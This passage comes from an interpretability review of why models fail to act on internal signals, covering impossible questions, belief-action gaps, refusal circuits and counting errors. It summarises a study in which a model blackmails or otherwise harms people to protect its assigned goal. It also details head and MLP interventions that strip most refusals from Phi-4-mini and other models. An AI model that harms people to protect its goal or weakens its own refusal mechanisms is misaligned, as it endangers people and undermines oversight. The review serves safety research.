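The paper's headline range of 33 to 52 points covers the ten best results in this table. Each is the highest result from the four strengths tested, and the subtraction results use only 15 to 29 questions per row. A language model did most of the labelling. Still, the effects are large and appear in several models, so later components can respond to the direction.

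The results at the weakest push are more informative about ordinary behaviour. If the two groups of questions form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.939 puts their centres about 2.2 standard deviations apart. The weakest push is 5, still more than twice that distance. Compared with a random push, adding it to valid questions changed about 1% more answers, while subtracting it from impossible questions changed 24% more on average.

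This asymmetry makes sense if the models rely on the signal to acknowledge an impossible question, but the signal alone is too weak to override a valid answer. In that case, recognition can affect behaviour. When a model answers an impossible question, the signal is probably still connected to the later components, but is too weak or only partly aligned with what they respond to.

A more direct test is to add the direction while a model answers impossible questions and count the invented answers. Du and Hu did this in 16 models with a simpler, automatic scoring method. At the best strength for each model, the rate of invented answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points in maths and 9 in code. These figures are measured against the unsteered models and don't subtract the effect of adding a random direction, so they probably overstate the benefit. Strengthening the signal seems to fix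 some of the failures but not most.

The method did not work for questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Invented answers fell by only 0.4 points, and the four models in the main steering experiment almost never responded that the answer was missing. Models may therefore use different mechanisms to detect undefined operations and missing evidence.

### A belief that does not change the action

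*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) studies the link between belief and action in four open-weight models that process images and text. Its test, Relay Chain, is a grid game in which two agents hold levers that keep gates open, and a traveller has to pass through both gates. The model sees four to eight frames of the game and has to say whether one of the agents saw the traveller cross, whether that agent knows what happened, and whether that agent should now release its lever. In half of the scenarios, the traveller crosses outside the agent's field of view.

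The researchers trained probes on true and false statements about what the agent had seen, and the probes separated the two with 78% to 94% accuracy. They then steered 56 attention heads ten standard deviations each way along the probe directions and compared the model's answers. They did the same with probes trained on statements about what the agent should do. The table shows how often the two pushes produced different answers in 144 scenarios.

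| Model | Belief direction, question about belief | Belief direction, question about action | Action direction, question about action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.9% | 5.6% | 0% |

Steering along the belief direction changed many answers about belief but almost none about action. Removing the direction, or steering at other token positions, also barely changed the choice of action. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent a partner's belief but don't use it to act.

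The last column weakens this conclusion because steering along the direction for the action itself never changed the action either. The experiment therefore has no positive control for the question that matters most. The same method did change answers about simple shapes in another dataset, but that does not show that it can change the action here. Without steering, the models answered that the agent should keep holding the lever in nearly every scenario. Their answers may not depend on belief, or their bias towards that answer may be too strong for steering of this strength to change it. The logits for the two answers could help distinguish these explanations.

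It is also unclear whether the models represented the agent's belief when they chose an action. The probes were trained on prompts that stated explicitly what the agent saw, and the question about action contains no such statement. Even when asked directly, the models were right in only 2% to 31% of scenarios in which the agent could not see the event. They mostly reported whether the traveller had crossed, not whether the agent had seen it.

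Majumdar and colleagues call the result a routing failure. By the definitions used here, it is closer to a possible readout failure, because they found no context in which the belief direction controlled the action. None of twelve different prompts, including some that asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave solved examples, made the action depend on belief, so the models may be unable to do this task.

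### Reading a situation correctly and acting wrongly

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied action by questioning models, without examining their activations. They tested a reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and 17 fast systems. Most of the fast systems were "System One models", which choose from a list of options in a single pass without writing any text. The tasks included household text games, customer service and web navigation.

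A system had to choose the next action in each of 19,663 situations. It also had to answer separate factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

| System | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts are right | Wrong action when a fact is wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
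|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.3% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 18.7% | 30.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8% | 19.1% | 30.1% | 78.0% |
| Clef-27B | 83.3% | 20.4% | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

Most errors follow correct reading (last column) mainly because misreading is rare (first column), which also helps to explain why the share of such errors tends to grow as systems improve. GPT-6.1 has all the facts right in 94.3% of cases, so if reading had no effect on action, it would also have them right in 94.3% of its errors. The actual figure is 85.2%. In all six systems, a wrong action was more likely after a misread fact.

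Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of each action in the three simulated environments and found that many actions they had scored as wrong were as good as the listed ones. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but was scored as choosing the wrong action, its choice was as good as a listed one in 34% of cases in one environment, 64% in another and 96% in the third.

A system can also answer all the factual questions correctly and still lack information it needs to choose an action. Li and colleagues propose testing for this by grouping all the situations that have the same correct answers to those questions, then checking whether at least one action is right in every situation in the group. If there is none, knowing those facts isn't enough to choose correctly.

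They then generated 1,200 situations in which the facts are enough to determine the right action. Each includes four rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition holds. JEV, a commercial System One model, reported the relevant facts almost perfectly and chose the right action every time when it received only a list of the facts. When it received the full history of events instead, its accuracy was 79.1%. Adding the relevant facts to the history raised accuracy to 97.4%, adding JEV's own earlier answers raised it to 96.8%, and adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%.

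JEV could therefore extract the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed to do both in one pass. This resembles a representation-action gap, but JEV may work out a fact only when asked about it. If so, the fact was not available when JEV chose an action, so there was no signal to carry to the output. Probing the activations of the open-weight systems while they choose an action could test this.

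The cause also differed between systems. True but irrelevant facts easily distracted Clef, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when the researchers removed them. Gemma had almost no difficulty with these problems. Most of GPT-6.1's remaining errors involved a misread fact.

In a more practical example from customer service, Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22% to 57% of 83 matched comparisons, depending on the system.

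In one of the household games, JEV's main problem was planning. Giving it relevant facts raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16. When asked for the sub-goal, JEV was right only 66.8% of the time. Many of its errors in this game therefore came from failing to work out the sub-goal, not from failing to use information it already had.

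### Choosing a harmful action and carrying it out

Safety researchers have built tests in which a model can protect a goal only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separated the choice to do harm from the action that follows. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts that combined 14 goals with 18 harms.

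The model first chose between the harmful option and refusal by giving a single letter. It then had to act by calling one of two simulated tools. The researchers inserted each letter into the transcript in turn, including letters that the model would rarely have chosen, and observed the action that followed. After the letter for harm, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After the letter for refusal, it did so about 3% of the time. If *w* is the probability that the model chooses harm, the probability of a harmful action is approximately:

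*P*(harmful action) = 0.034 + 0.947*w*

In this set-up, the model nearly always carries out its choice, so a failure to refuse must arise before or during the choice. This may be partly because the task makes consistency easy. The model acts immediately after seeing a letter it appears to have written, and each tool corresponds directly to one letter.

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the severity of the harm affects the choice. They had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, and used the answers to place each on a scale. They then predicted the difference between the logits for the two letters:

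logit(harm) − logit(refusal) ≈ *a* + *b* × goal importance − *c* × harm severity

The equation explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it, compared with 30% for harm severity alone. More severe harms made refusal more likely, and more important goals made it less likely. The model's assessment of harm, or something closely related to it, therefore seems to influence the choice, but an important enough goal can outweigh it, which would not be a readout failure. These results come from logits and answers, so they don't identify an internal harm signal or show how one affects the choice.

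The response format also affected how often the model's responses were harmful. The researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios. When the model described its next action in a sentence, 47.8% of its responses were harmful. When it had to call a tool in the same scenarios, 73.8% were. Epifantsev and colleagues found a comparable effect when they replaced open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones. The difference between formats could be a routing failure if the model's internal harm signal is equally strong in both, which researchers could test with a probe.

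In a more realistic version, the model had to discover the conflict by reading messages in a simulated mailbox. Only 2.8% of these runs ended in a harmful action, mostly because 84% ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Of the remaining runs, about one in six ended in the harmful action. A low rate of harmful actions in a test like this may therefore mean that the model rarely reached the point of choosing.

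## Which components turn recognition into refusal?

Two studies try to identify the attention heads and MLP blocks that lead from a harmful request to a refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) describes an attention head that sets off a chain of later heads. Weng and colleagues describe a handover from attention blocks to MLP blocks. Both studies examined Qwen3-8B but disagree about how much its MLP blocks contribute.

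### A trigger and its amplifiers

Frank gave 120 pairs of questions to Qwen3-8B. One question in each pair was about a politically sensitive subject in China, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The other had the same form but a different subject, such as the Berlin Wall in 1989.

At layers 15 and 16, a signal forms that distinguishes the two kinds of question. It reflects context as well as vocabulary. In a small set of 17 prompts, those with the same keyword scored 6.2 along the political direction when they were about tourism and 8.2 when they were openly political. But the score doesn't determine the response, because Qwen gave a factual answer to one question that scored 8.19 and refused another that scored 7.76.

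At layer 17, one attention head attends mainly to the sensitive word in the political question and to punctuation in the control question. Several heads in layers 22 and 23 attend to formatting tokens instead, and they push the output more directly towards refusal. Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate and proposes that it detects the political signal and writes a vector that the later heads amplify.

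### Why output attribution misses the trigger

Frank used four methods to find these heads. Output attribution measures how strongly each component pushes the first token of the reply towards refusal. The residual stream is a sum, so each component's contribution *x* can have its own score:

attribution = *x* · (*u*(refusal) − *u*(answer))

Here *u*(refusal) is the average output vector for a set of refusal tokens, and *u*(answer) is the output vector for the token that would begin an answer to the control question. Frank rescaled *x* as the model's final layer does, then subtracted the score on the control question from the score on the sensitive one. The layer-17 head ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads, and small changes to the definition moved it no higher than 277th.

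A trigger can rank low in attribution because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the output. Suppose a trigger writes a vector that has no direct effect on any output token, and ten later heads read this vector and each add 0.5 towards refusal. Attribution gives the trigger 0 and each later head 0.5. But switching off the trigger removes all 5 units, while switching off one later head removes 0.5.

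In directional intervention, a researcher changes a head's output and measures the effect on the model's predictions. Frank used the formula from the censorship study with α = 5, which reverses the component along the political direction and makes it four times as large. In a first sample of 24 pairs, a head in layer 22 had the largest effect and the layer-17 head had the sixth largest.

The main evidence for the trigger comes from interchange. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. Let ℓ(*p*) be the average negative log-probability of that answer's tokens after prompt *p*, so that a higher value means a less likely answer. For a sensitive question *s* and its control *c*:

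gap = ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*c*)

necessity = [ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*s*, with the head's activation from *c*)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(*c*, with the head's activation from *s*) − ℓ(*c*)] / gap

Necessity is the share of the gap that closes when the head is made to behave as it does on the control question. Sufficiency is the share of the gap that appears when the head is made to behave as it does on the sensitive question. Frank averaged the changes and the gap over all pairs, then divided the average change by the average gap. Among the ten heads tested, the layer-17 head scored highest on the two measures combined.

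The last method, knockout, sets the trigger's output to zero and remeasures the attribution of later heads. Frank applied all four methods to three models, using harmful requests instead of political questions for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the trigger head | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.37% | 8.45% |
| Sufficiency | 0.34% | 3.31% | 1.34% |
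| Later heads weakened by knockout | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

### What the small percentages measure

A shuffling test gave a probability of about 0.0001 that any of the ten heads in Qwen would match the trigger's combined score by chance. The effect is therefore probably real but very small. Replacing the trigger's activation closes about a hundredth of the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects refusal. Even if the model censors nothing, an answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square because it describes the wrong event. This inflates the gap and makes every percentage smaller. A head could therefore pass both interchange tests just by carrying the subject of the question to later layers. This is a serious alternative explanation for the layer-17 head, which attends to the word that names the subject. Frank matched the questions for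 structure and seriousness but acknowledges that other differences may remain.

The knockout results are harder to explain this way, because they measure a push towards refusal words. In Qwen, knocking out the trigger weakened five later heads by 5% to 26% and strengthened a sixth by 10%. Suppression averaged 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths, none of which exceeded 7.7%. This is good evidence that the later heads depend partly on the trigger, although the control used only 20 pairs.

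Some of the suppression could come from how attribution is measured. In Gemma, knocking out the trigger slightly changed the attribution of two heads in earlier layers, whose outputs can't depend on it. Attribution divides by the size of the final residual vector, so removing any head can rescale every other head's score.

### Refusals that survive without the trigger

Frank's most direct test used the text that Phi-4-mini wrote in response to harmful requests. In an automated screen, all 30 refusals remained when Frank removed the trigger head, and 18 remained after an intervention on 26 heads. In a later experiment, human raters judged the answers without knowing which intervention had produced each one. The first two raters agreed on 194 of 198 answers, and a third decided the other four.

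| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Trigger head alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the trigger's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Intervening on the trigger had no clear effect, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 8. The ten-head intervention removed most refusals. Of the 15 requests tested both with and without it, 11 changed from refusal to another answer and none changed in the other direction. The 26-head group had a somewhat smaller effect, but the difference between 8 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

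These results suggest that attention heads in several layers jointly control refusal in Phi-4-mini. Intervening on five or seven heads in a single layer did little, which makes those two groups a useful comparison, but a random group of ten heads spread across the same layers would be a better control. The raters judged only whether each answer was a refusal, so some of the non-refusals may have been confused rather than compliant.

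In Gemma, an intervention on several groups of heads at once changed only one of 30 refusals. Qwen, which refuses much less often, has had no comparable human-scored test of the trigger. An automated check found 9 refusals among Qwen's answers to the 120 political questions, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. According to automated judges, subtracting the political direction from the activations at the detection layer stopped Qwen from refusing all eight questions about Tiananmen Square. The signal can therefore control refusal on that topic, but this result doesn't show that it does so through the layer-17 head.

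Internal measurements also failed to predict which requests Phi would still refuse after a given intervention. Frank compared the model's refusals with the change that each intervention made along a direction separating harmful from harmless requests. The correlation was 0.43 across all the interventions but −0.09 within the same intervention, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22.

On this evidence, "early contributor" would be a better name than "gate" for these heads. A gate has to open before anything can pass through, but Phi almost always refuses even without the head, and in Qwen the later heads keep most of their strength when the trigger is gone. Frank's discussion similarly describes a local trigger within a distributed cascade rather than a single head that executes the policy.

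The case for a general gate-and-amplifier design is weaker still. Frank screened nine more models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found a candidate trigger in each, with a necessity of 1.0% to 4.7%. But in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-72B, the candidate is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to trigger. The candidate in Llama-3.2-3B was in layer 13 when Frank used only 16 pairs. In Llama-3.3-70B, two selection methods produced different candidates.

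### From attention to MLP blocks

Weng and colleagues measured whole attention and MLP blocks instead of single heads, in 18 pairs of models from before and after instruction training. They trained probes on the output of each block to see how well it distinguished harmful from harmless requests. To measure support for refusal, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream before and after each block:

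support = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

The refusal words include "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance words include "Sure" and "Here". A block's score is how much it changes support on harmful requests minus how much it changes support on harmless ones.

In all 36 models, probes worked better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs. Instruction training did not consistently improve the probes, so the models could already distinguish harmful requests before it. The MLP blocks' total support for refusal rose with training in all 18 pairs, while the attention total rose in 12. The MLP blocks also became more specific, pushing towards refusal words 1.1 times as strongly as towards random control words before training and 4.2 times as strongly afterwards.

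The MLP contribution also seemed to move to the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers provided a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution before training and 64% after. This shift is less certain, because the researchers used a chat template only for the trained models. When both models in a pair received identical inputs, total MLP support still rose in all six pairs tested, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two.

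Like output attribution, this measure can miss a block's indirect effects. It credits a block only for changes that the logit lens can already decode as refusal or compliance words. If a middle block writes a signal that later blocks turn into a refusal, the later blocks get most of the credit. The concentration in late blocks therefore shows where refusal words gain support, but earlier blocks may determine whether the model refuses.

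In six Qwen reasoning models, harmfulness remained decodable throughout the thinking, but the MLP blocks added little support for refusal until just before the answer, where the median score jumped to 16.8. This fits the view that the plateau Yin and colleagues found before the refusal cliff reflects recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. The evidence is limited because a model would be unlikely to produce a word such as "Sorry" in the middle of a thought anyway. The jump also comes at the same point where Yin and colleagues found heads that suppress refusal, so the final response may depend on the balance between the MLP blocks' support for refusal and the heads' suppression of it.

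### Resetting the MLP blocks

Weng and colleagues tested whether attention blocks affect refusal through MLP blocks, using 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests. They replaced the outputs of a few attention blocks on one request with those from the other, at the last token before the reply. They then repeated this while resetting a few later MLP blocks to their original outputs. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each model refused with thinking off.

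| Model | No intervention | Attention from harmful requests | Same, with MLP outputs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the four models, information from the attention blocks was enough to cause extra refusals, and resetting the MLP blocks prevented most of them. The reverse experiment had weaker effects. In Gemma, attention outputs from harmless requests raised the number of harmful requests answered from 4 to 22, and resetting the MLP blocks lowered it to 5, but the number barely changed in Llama and Qwen3.5. The effect was also small in the three models tested with thinking on.

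Resetting attention blocks in the same later layers removed much less of the shift towards refusal, which supports a special role for MLP blocks. The choice of MLP blocks mattered more in Qwen3 than in Gemma. In Qwen3, resetting the selected blocks removed 65% of the shift, compared with 30% for a random set of later MLP blocks. In Gemma, the figures were 82% and 74%, so much of the effect there may pass through many late MLP blocks rather than a few specialised ones.

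### Using both signals to choose a reminder

Weng and colleagues used these measurements to build Sentinel, which can add reminders to a request before the model replies. A classifier uses probe scores from selected attention blocks and refusal scores from selected MLP blocks to predict how the model will respond. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. The researchers tested it on eight models, using adversarial requests that each model had previously answered and harmless ones that it had previously refused.

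| Method | Adversarial requests answered | Previously refused harmless requests refused | Ordinary requests refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 61.6% |
| Always a safety reminder | 30.5% | 85.2% | 2.9% | 39.5% |
| Always a helpfulness reminder | 68.2% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Sentinel, attention scores only | 39.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Sentinel, MLP scores only | 37.2% | 67.5% | 0.3% | 35.0% |
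| Sentinel, both | 35.2% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 30.3% |

Sentinel had the lowest average error, mainly because it reduced unnecessary refusals without answering many more adversarial requests than the safety reminder did. Recognition scores and refusal scores both helped, as expected if some failures occur in recognition and others after it. Requests disguised as harmless tasks had the lowest recognition scores, while other adversarial requests had higher recognition scores but still produced little support for refusal.

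The advantage depends on having separate scores for each layer. When the researchers averaged them into one attention score and one MLP score, the average error rose to 39.3%, almost the same as when a safety reminder was always added. The researchers kept all versions of a request in the same set, but the training and test sets included the same types of attack. Adversarial prompts of the same type often share a recognisable style, so a classifier trained on the text of the same requests would be a useful comparison.

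### How much do the MLP blocks contribute?

Both Frank and Weng et al. agree that attention picks up the sensitive content of a request and that its effect on refusal depends on later components. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) similarly distinguishes attention heads that detect harm from those that promote refusal, and reports that individual MLP neurons also take part.

The two accounts differ on which components then push the model towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, Frank attributes about 77% of the direct contribution to attention heads and 23% to MLP blocks. Weng and colleagues' scores for the same model total 16.7 for the MLP blocks and −1.9 for the attention blocks.

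The different prompts probably explain part of this. Frank used political questions, most of which Qwen doesn't refuse, while Weng and colleagues used harmful requests. Frank's figure for the MLP blocks rises from 23% to about 61% when the prompts focus on a single topic. How each paper adds up contributions may also matter. Weng and colleagues found that attention blocks in trained models push away from refusal slightly more than towards it, so the two nearly cancel. If Frank's shares count pushes in both directions, attention could have a large share and still contribute little overall.

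Frank's interchange tests are also consistent with a large role for MLPs. The most influential MLP blocks in Qwen had necessity scores of 5.2 to 8.7 on a measure of change along the political direction, compared with about 2 for the trigger head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP block is much larger than one head, but the result means that a circuit made only of attention heads leaves out an important part of the mechanism.

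Other evidence is similarly divided. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) measured each block's contribution to the refusal direction in four models. The largest individual contributions came from attention blocks. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B contributed in the opposite direction. In Phi-4-mini, the paper's search for the most important components kept only two of 14 attention blocks, one of them in layer 13, which also contains Frank's trigger.

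These results conflict less with Weng and colleagues' account than they seem to. Siu and colleagues examined roughly the first half of each network, so they did not measure the late MLP blocks. They also derived the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so a large attention contribution may partly reflect recognition of harm.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, provide separate evidence that the MLP blocks contribute to refusal. They copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without this training. They then tested three sets of 30 requests that the first model refused and the second answered. In the Qwen-based pair, copying the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama-based pair, the figures were 21,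 4 and 17 for MLP weights and 5, 0 and 0 for attention weights. However, the MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks in the Qwen-based pair and about four times as many in the Llama-based pair, so copying them changes much more of the model.

When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals in every test. These layers are in the first half of both networks, well before the late blocks where Weng and colleagues measured the strongest support for refusal. Both results could be correct if training mainly changes what the earlier MLP blocks write and the late blocks convert that output into refusal words. The MLP blocks would then resemble the attention heads Frank studied, where the heads with the largest direct effect on the output are not the ones that trigger refusal.

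## Why would a represented danger fail to control the output?

Experiments so far suggest eight explanations for why a model might represent a danger but not act on it. Several can be true of the same model, and some describe how others come about. The explanations predict different experimental results, but few researchers have designed experiments to tell them apart.

A simple score helps to separate three of them. Suppose a model refuses a request when

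*gs* − *c* > 3

*s* is the size of the harm signal, *g* is the effect of one unit of that signal on the decision, and *c* is the support for answering that comes from other sources. In this invented example, the model refuses one request and answers the other three, each for a different reason.

| Request | *g* | *s* | *c* | Score | Score after adding 5 units of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
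| Refused | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Answered because of geometry | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Answered because the signal is weak | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Answered because of competition | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The three answered requests have the same score, so they can't be told apart by the model's behaviour. Steering can identify the geometric failure, because adding five units of signal raises that request's score by 1 instead of 2. Measuring the signal in the other two then shows which one has a weak signal and which has a signal outweighed by something else. Real networks aren't linear, so the comparison would only work with small steering changes and closely matched requests.

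### The decision depends on a different direction

If the components that produce a decision respond to a direction nearly perpendicular to the harm signal, each unit of the signal has little effect on the decision. Steering along the harm direction at its natural strength should then have little effect in any context, but steering along the direction those components respond to should change the decision on the same prompts.

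Impossible questions are the best-known candidate for the geometric explanation, because Du and Hu found that the impossibility direction was almost perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction. They also compared eight combinations of model and subject after the fact. When the impossibility signal was more closely coupled to behaviour, it tended to take a weaker push to stop the model acknowledging the problem (rank correlation −0.86). This fits the geometric explanation, but the eight combinations come from only four models.

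Zhao and colleagues' steering of Llama3 showed that a low cosine is weak evidence by itself. Liu proposes that error signals are entangled with medical reasoning. In this variant of the geometric explanation, the signal shares directions with the computation it should correct.

A more direct test would use the gradient of the refusal score with respect to the activation, which is the direction in which a small change affects the score most. If geometry is the cause, the cosine similarity between this gradient and the harm signal should be low in ordinary requests as well as in those where the model fails.

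### The signal is too weak

On this explanation, the pathway works, but the signal is too weak to change the decision. If so, within one context, the requests a model answers should carry weaker signals than those it refuses, and modestly strengthening the signal should change its response.

This account also fits how models respond to impossible questions. The signal tended to be weaker when a model answered anyway, and strengthening it prevented some of the invented answers.

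But signal strength can't fully explain these failures. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed a great deal but the harm signal hardly changed. Frank found that Qwen3-8B answered a political question that produced a stronger signal than a question it refused. Researchers could test how much strength explains by comparing refusal rates for requests that have equally strong signals but differ in topic and format. If strength is the whole explanation, the rates should match.

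### A later component replaces the answer

A component late in the network might replace the signal, or an answer based on it. If so, removing that component should restore the right answer. The most detailed study of this possibility is *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, by Sohan Venkatesh, which is about counting rather than safety.

Venkatesh asked five small models how many times a word appears in a list, such as ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Each model gave the same answer on every run.

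A probe for each layer then predicted the count from the last token's activations, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onward. At the last layer, the probe explained 93% in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered wrongly, and 84% to 86% in the two models that answered correctly. A higher probe score therefore didn't mean that the model used the count better.

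The probe may have detected the prompt's length. In these 13 prompts, each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so length and count rose together exactly. Adding unrelated words elsewhere in the prompt would separate them, but the study includes no such control.

In all three failing models, the logit lens traced the wrong answers to an MLP block at 85% to 93% of the network's depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 before this block and 8 after it, whether the list had 8 words or 15. The measurements suggest that the block replaces a provisional answer and leaves the count in place, rather than overwriting a correctly encoded count, as Venkatesh concludes. A probe could still read the count after the block, and the 12 that the block replaced was wrong for almost every list.

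Setting this block's output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B never produced a correct answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and switched to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. For eight words, its answer changed from the correct 8 to 7. The block contributes to the failure, but other components must too.

The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B. Venkatesh replaced the late block's output with its average on lists of different words. The model had answered 14 for 10, 11 and 12 repetitions, and after the replacement it answered 11, 11 and 13. Only one of these is exactly right, but the answers now roughly follow the count. The edited model also answered 8 and 9 for lists of eight and nine, so the change can't be explained only by the replacement favouring 11, which it might do because the model answers 11 for ten different words.

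When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10, and the late block now pushed towards that answer. This fits a routing failure, since the count seems to control the answer in one format but not in another. But every list in this comparison had ten words, so 10 could also be a default answer. The same problem affects a test in which Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted repeated digits. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B answers correctly with commas in one part and incorrectly in another.

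### Crowding near the output

In *Count Me If You Can* (ICML 2026), Bai and Mehrotra attribute counting errors in two models of about 30 billion parameters to the geometry of their activations. The count was still linearly recoverable when the models answered wrongly, but near the output, the average activations for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

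Crowding could cause a model to confuse neighbouring counts. If a model outputs the count whose average activation is nearest, and neighbouring averages are six standard deviations of noise apart, it makes an error 0.3% of the time. The error rate rises to 32% when the averages are two standard deviations apart, and to 62% when they are one apart. A probe can make fewer errors than the model by using directions with less noise.

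Crowding should produce answers close to the true count, while a block that writes a fixed answer should produce the same number for many different counts. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) has relevant data from seven models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, all given the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model miscounted a list, a probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for shuffled labels.

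The models made different errors. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven, and it often replaced an odd count with a nearby even number. OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and Llama usually counted too low. A blurred count combined with a bias towards even answers would fit Qwen's errors better than crowding or a fixed answer, neither of which predicts a preference for even numbers.

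In both accounts, late MLP blocks also play a role. Bai and Mehrotra suppressed some of these blocks, which improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without harming low counts. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed a late block's output at half strength, they corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same edit corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182, so changing a late block does not fix the errors in every model.

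These failures occur at much higher counts in the strongest models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to about 317, apart from a few slips, and then failed within a narrow range. Wrong answers again clustered on particular numbers, in this case round numbers. Format still made a large difference, as another frontier model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. The study measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the correct count was still present inside them.

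### The model reads the wrong item

A model could represent every fact in a request correctly but base its answer on a fact about the wrong thing. If a message mentions a harmless chemical and a dangerous one, for example, the answer might depend on the properties of the harmless one. Changing the dangerous chemical would then have little effect on the answer, while changing the harmless one would have a large effect.

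Yoshiyuki Ootani found this in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*. The models had only 6,000 to 10,000 parameters, and their world contained two objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, so Ootani could test all 256 possible states. During training the models answered questions about both objects' colours and the left object's shape, but never about the right object's shape.

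When Ootani asked for the right object's shape, a question left out of training, a probe could decode the correct answer about 95% of the time. In one version of the experiment, the models' answer followed a change to the right object's shape in only 22% of cases, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, but followed a change to the left object's shape in 86%. On the question about the left object's shape, which the models had practised, the answer always followed the correct object. When Ootani left that question out of training instead, the models made the opposite mistake and used the right object.

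This is strong evidence that these models depend on the wrong object, because it comes from changing the input rather than from a probe. The decoding result is less impressive because the models received the full state as a vector added to every token, so the correct shape was available at the last position from the start. In a language model, attention would first have to carry the fact to that position. Ootani has withdrawn several other claims from the paper's first version, but the result about the wrong object doesn't depend on them.

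Evidence for the same failure in larger models is only indirect. Majumdar and colleagues' models may have used the wrong fact when they answered questions about an agent's belief, but they may instead never have inferred what the agent saw. Researchers could test for wrong binding in safety by writing requests about two people or two substances, then swapping which person is in danger or which substance is dangerous.

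### Something else outweighs the danger

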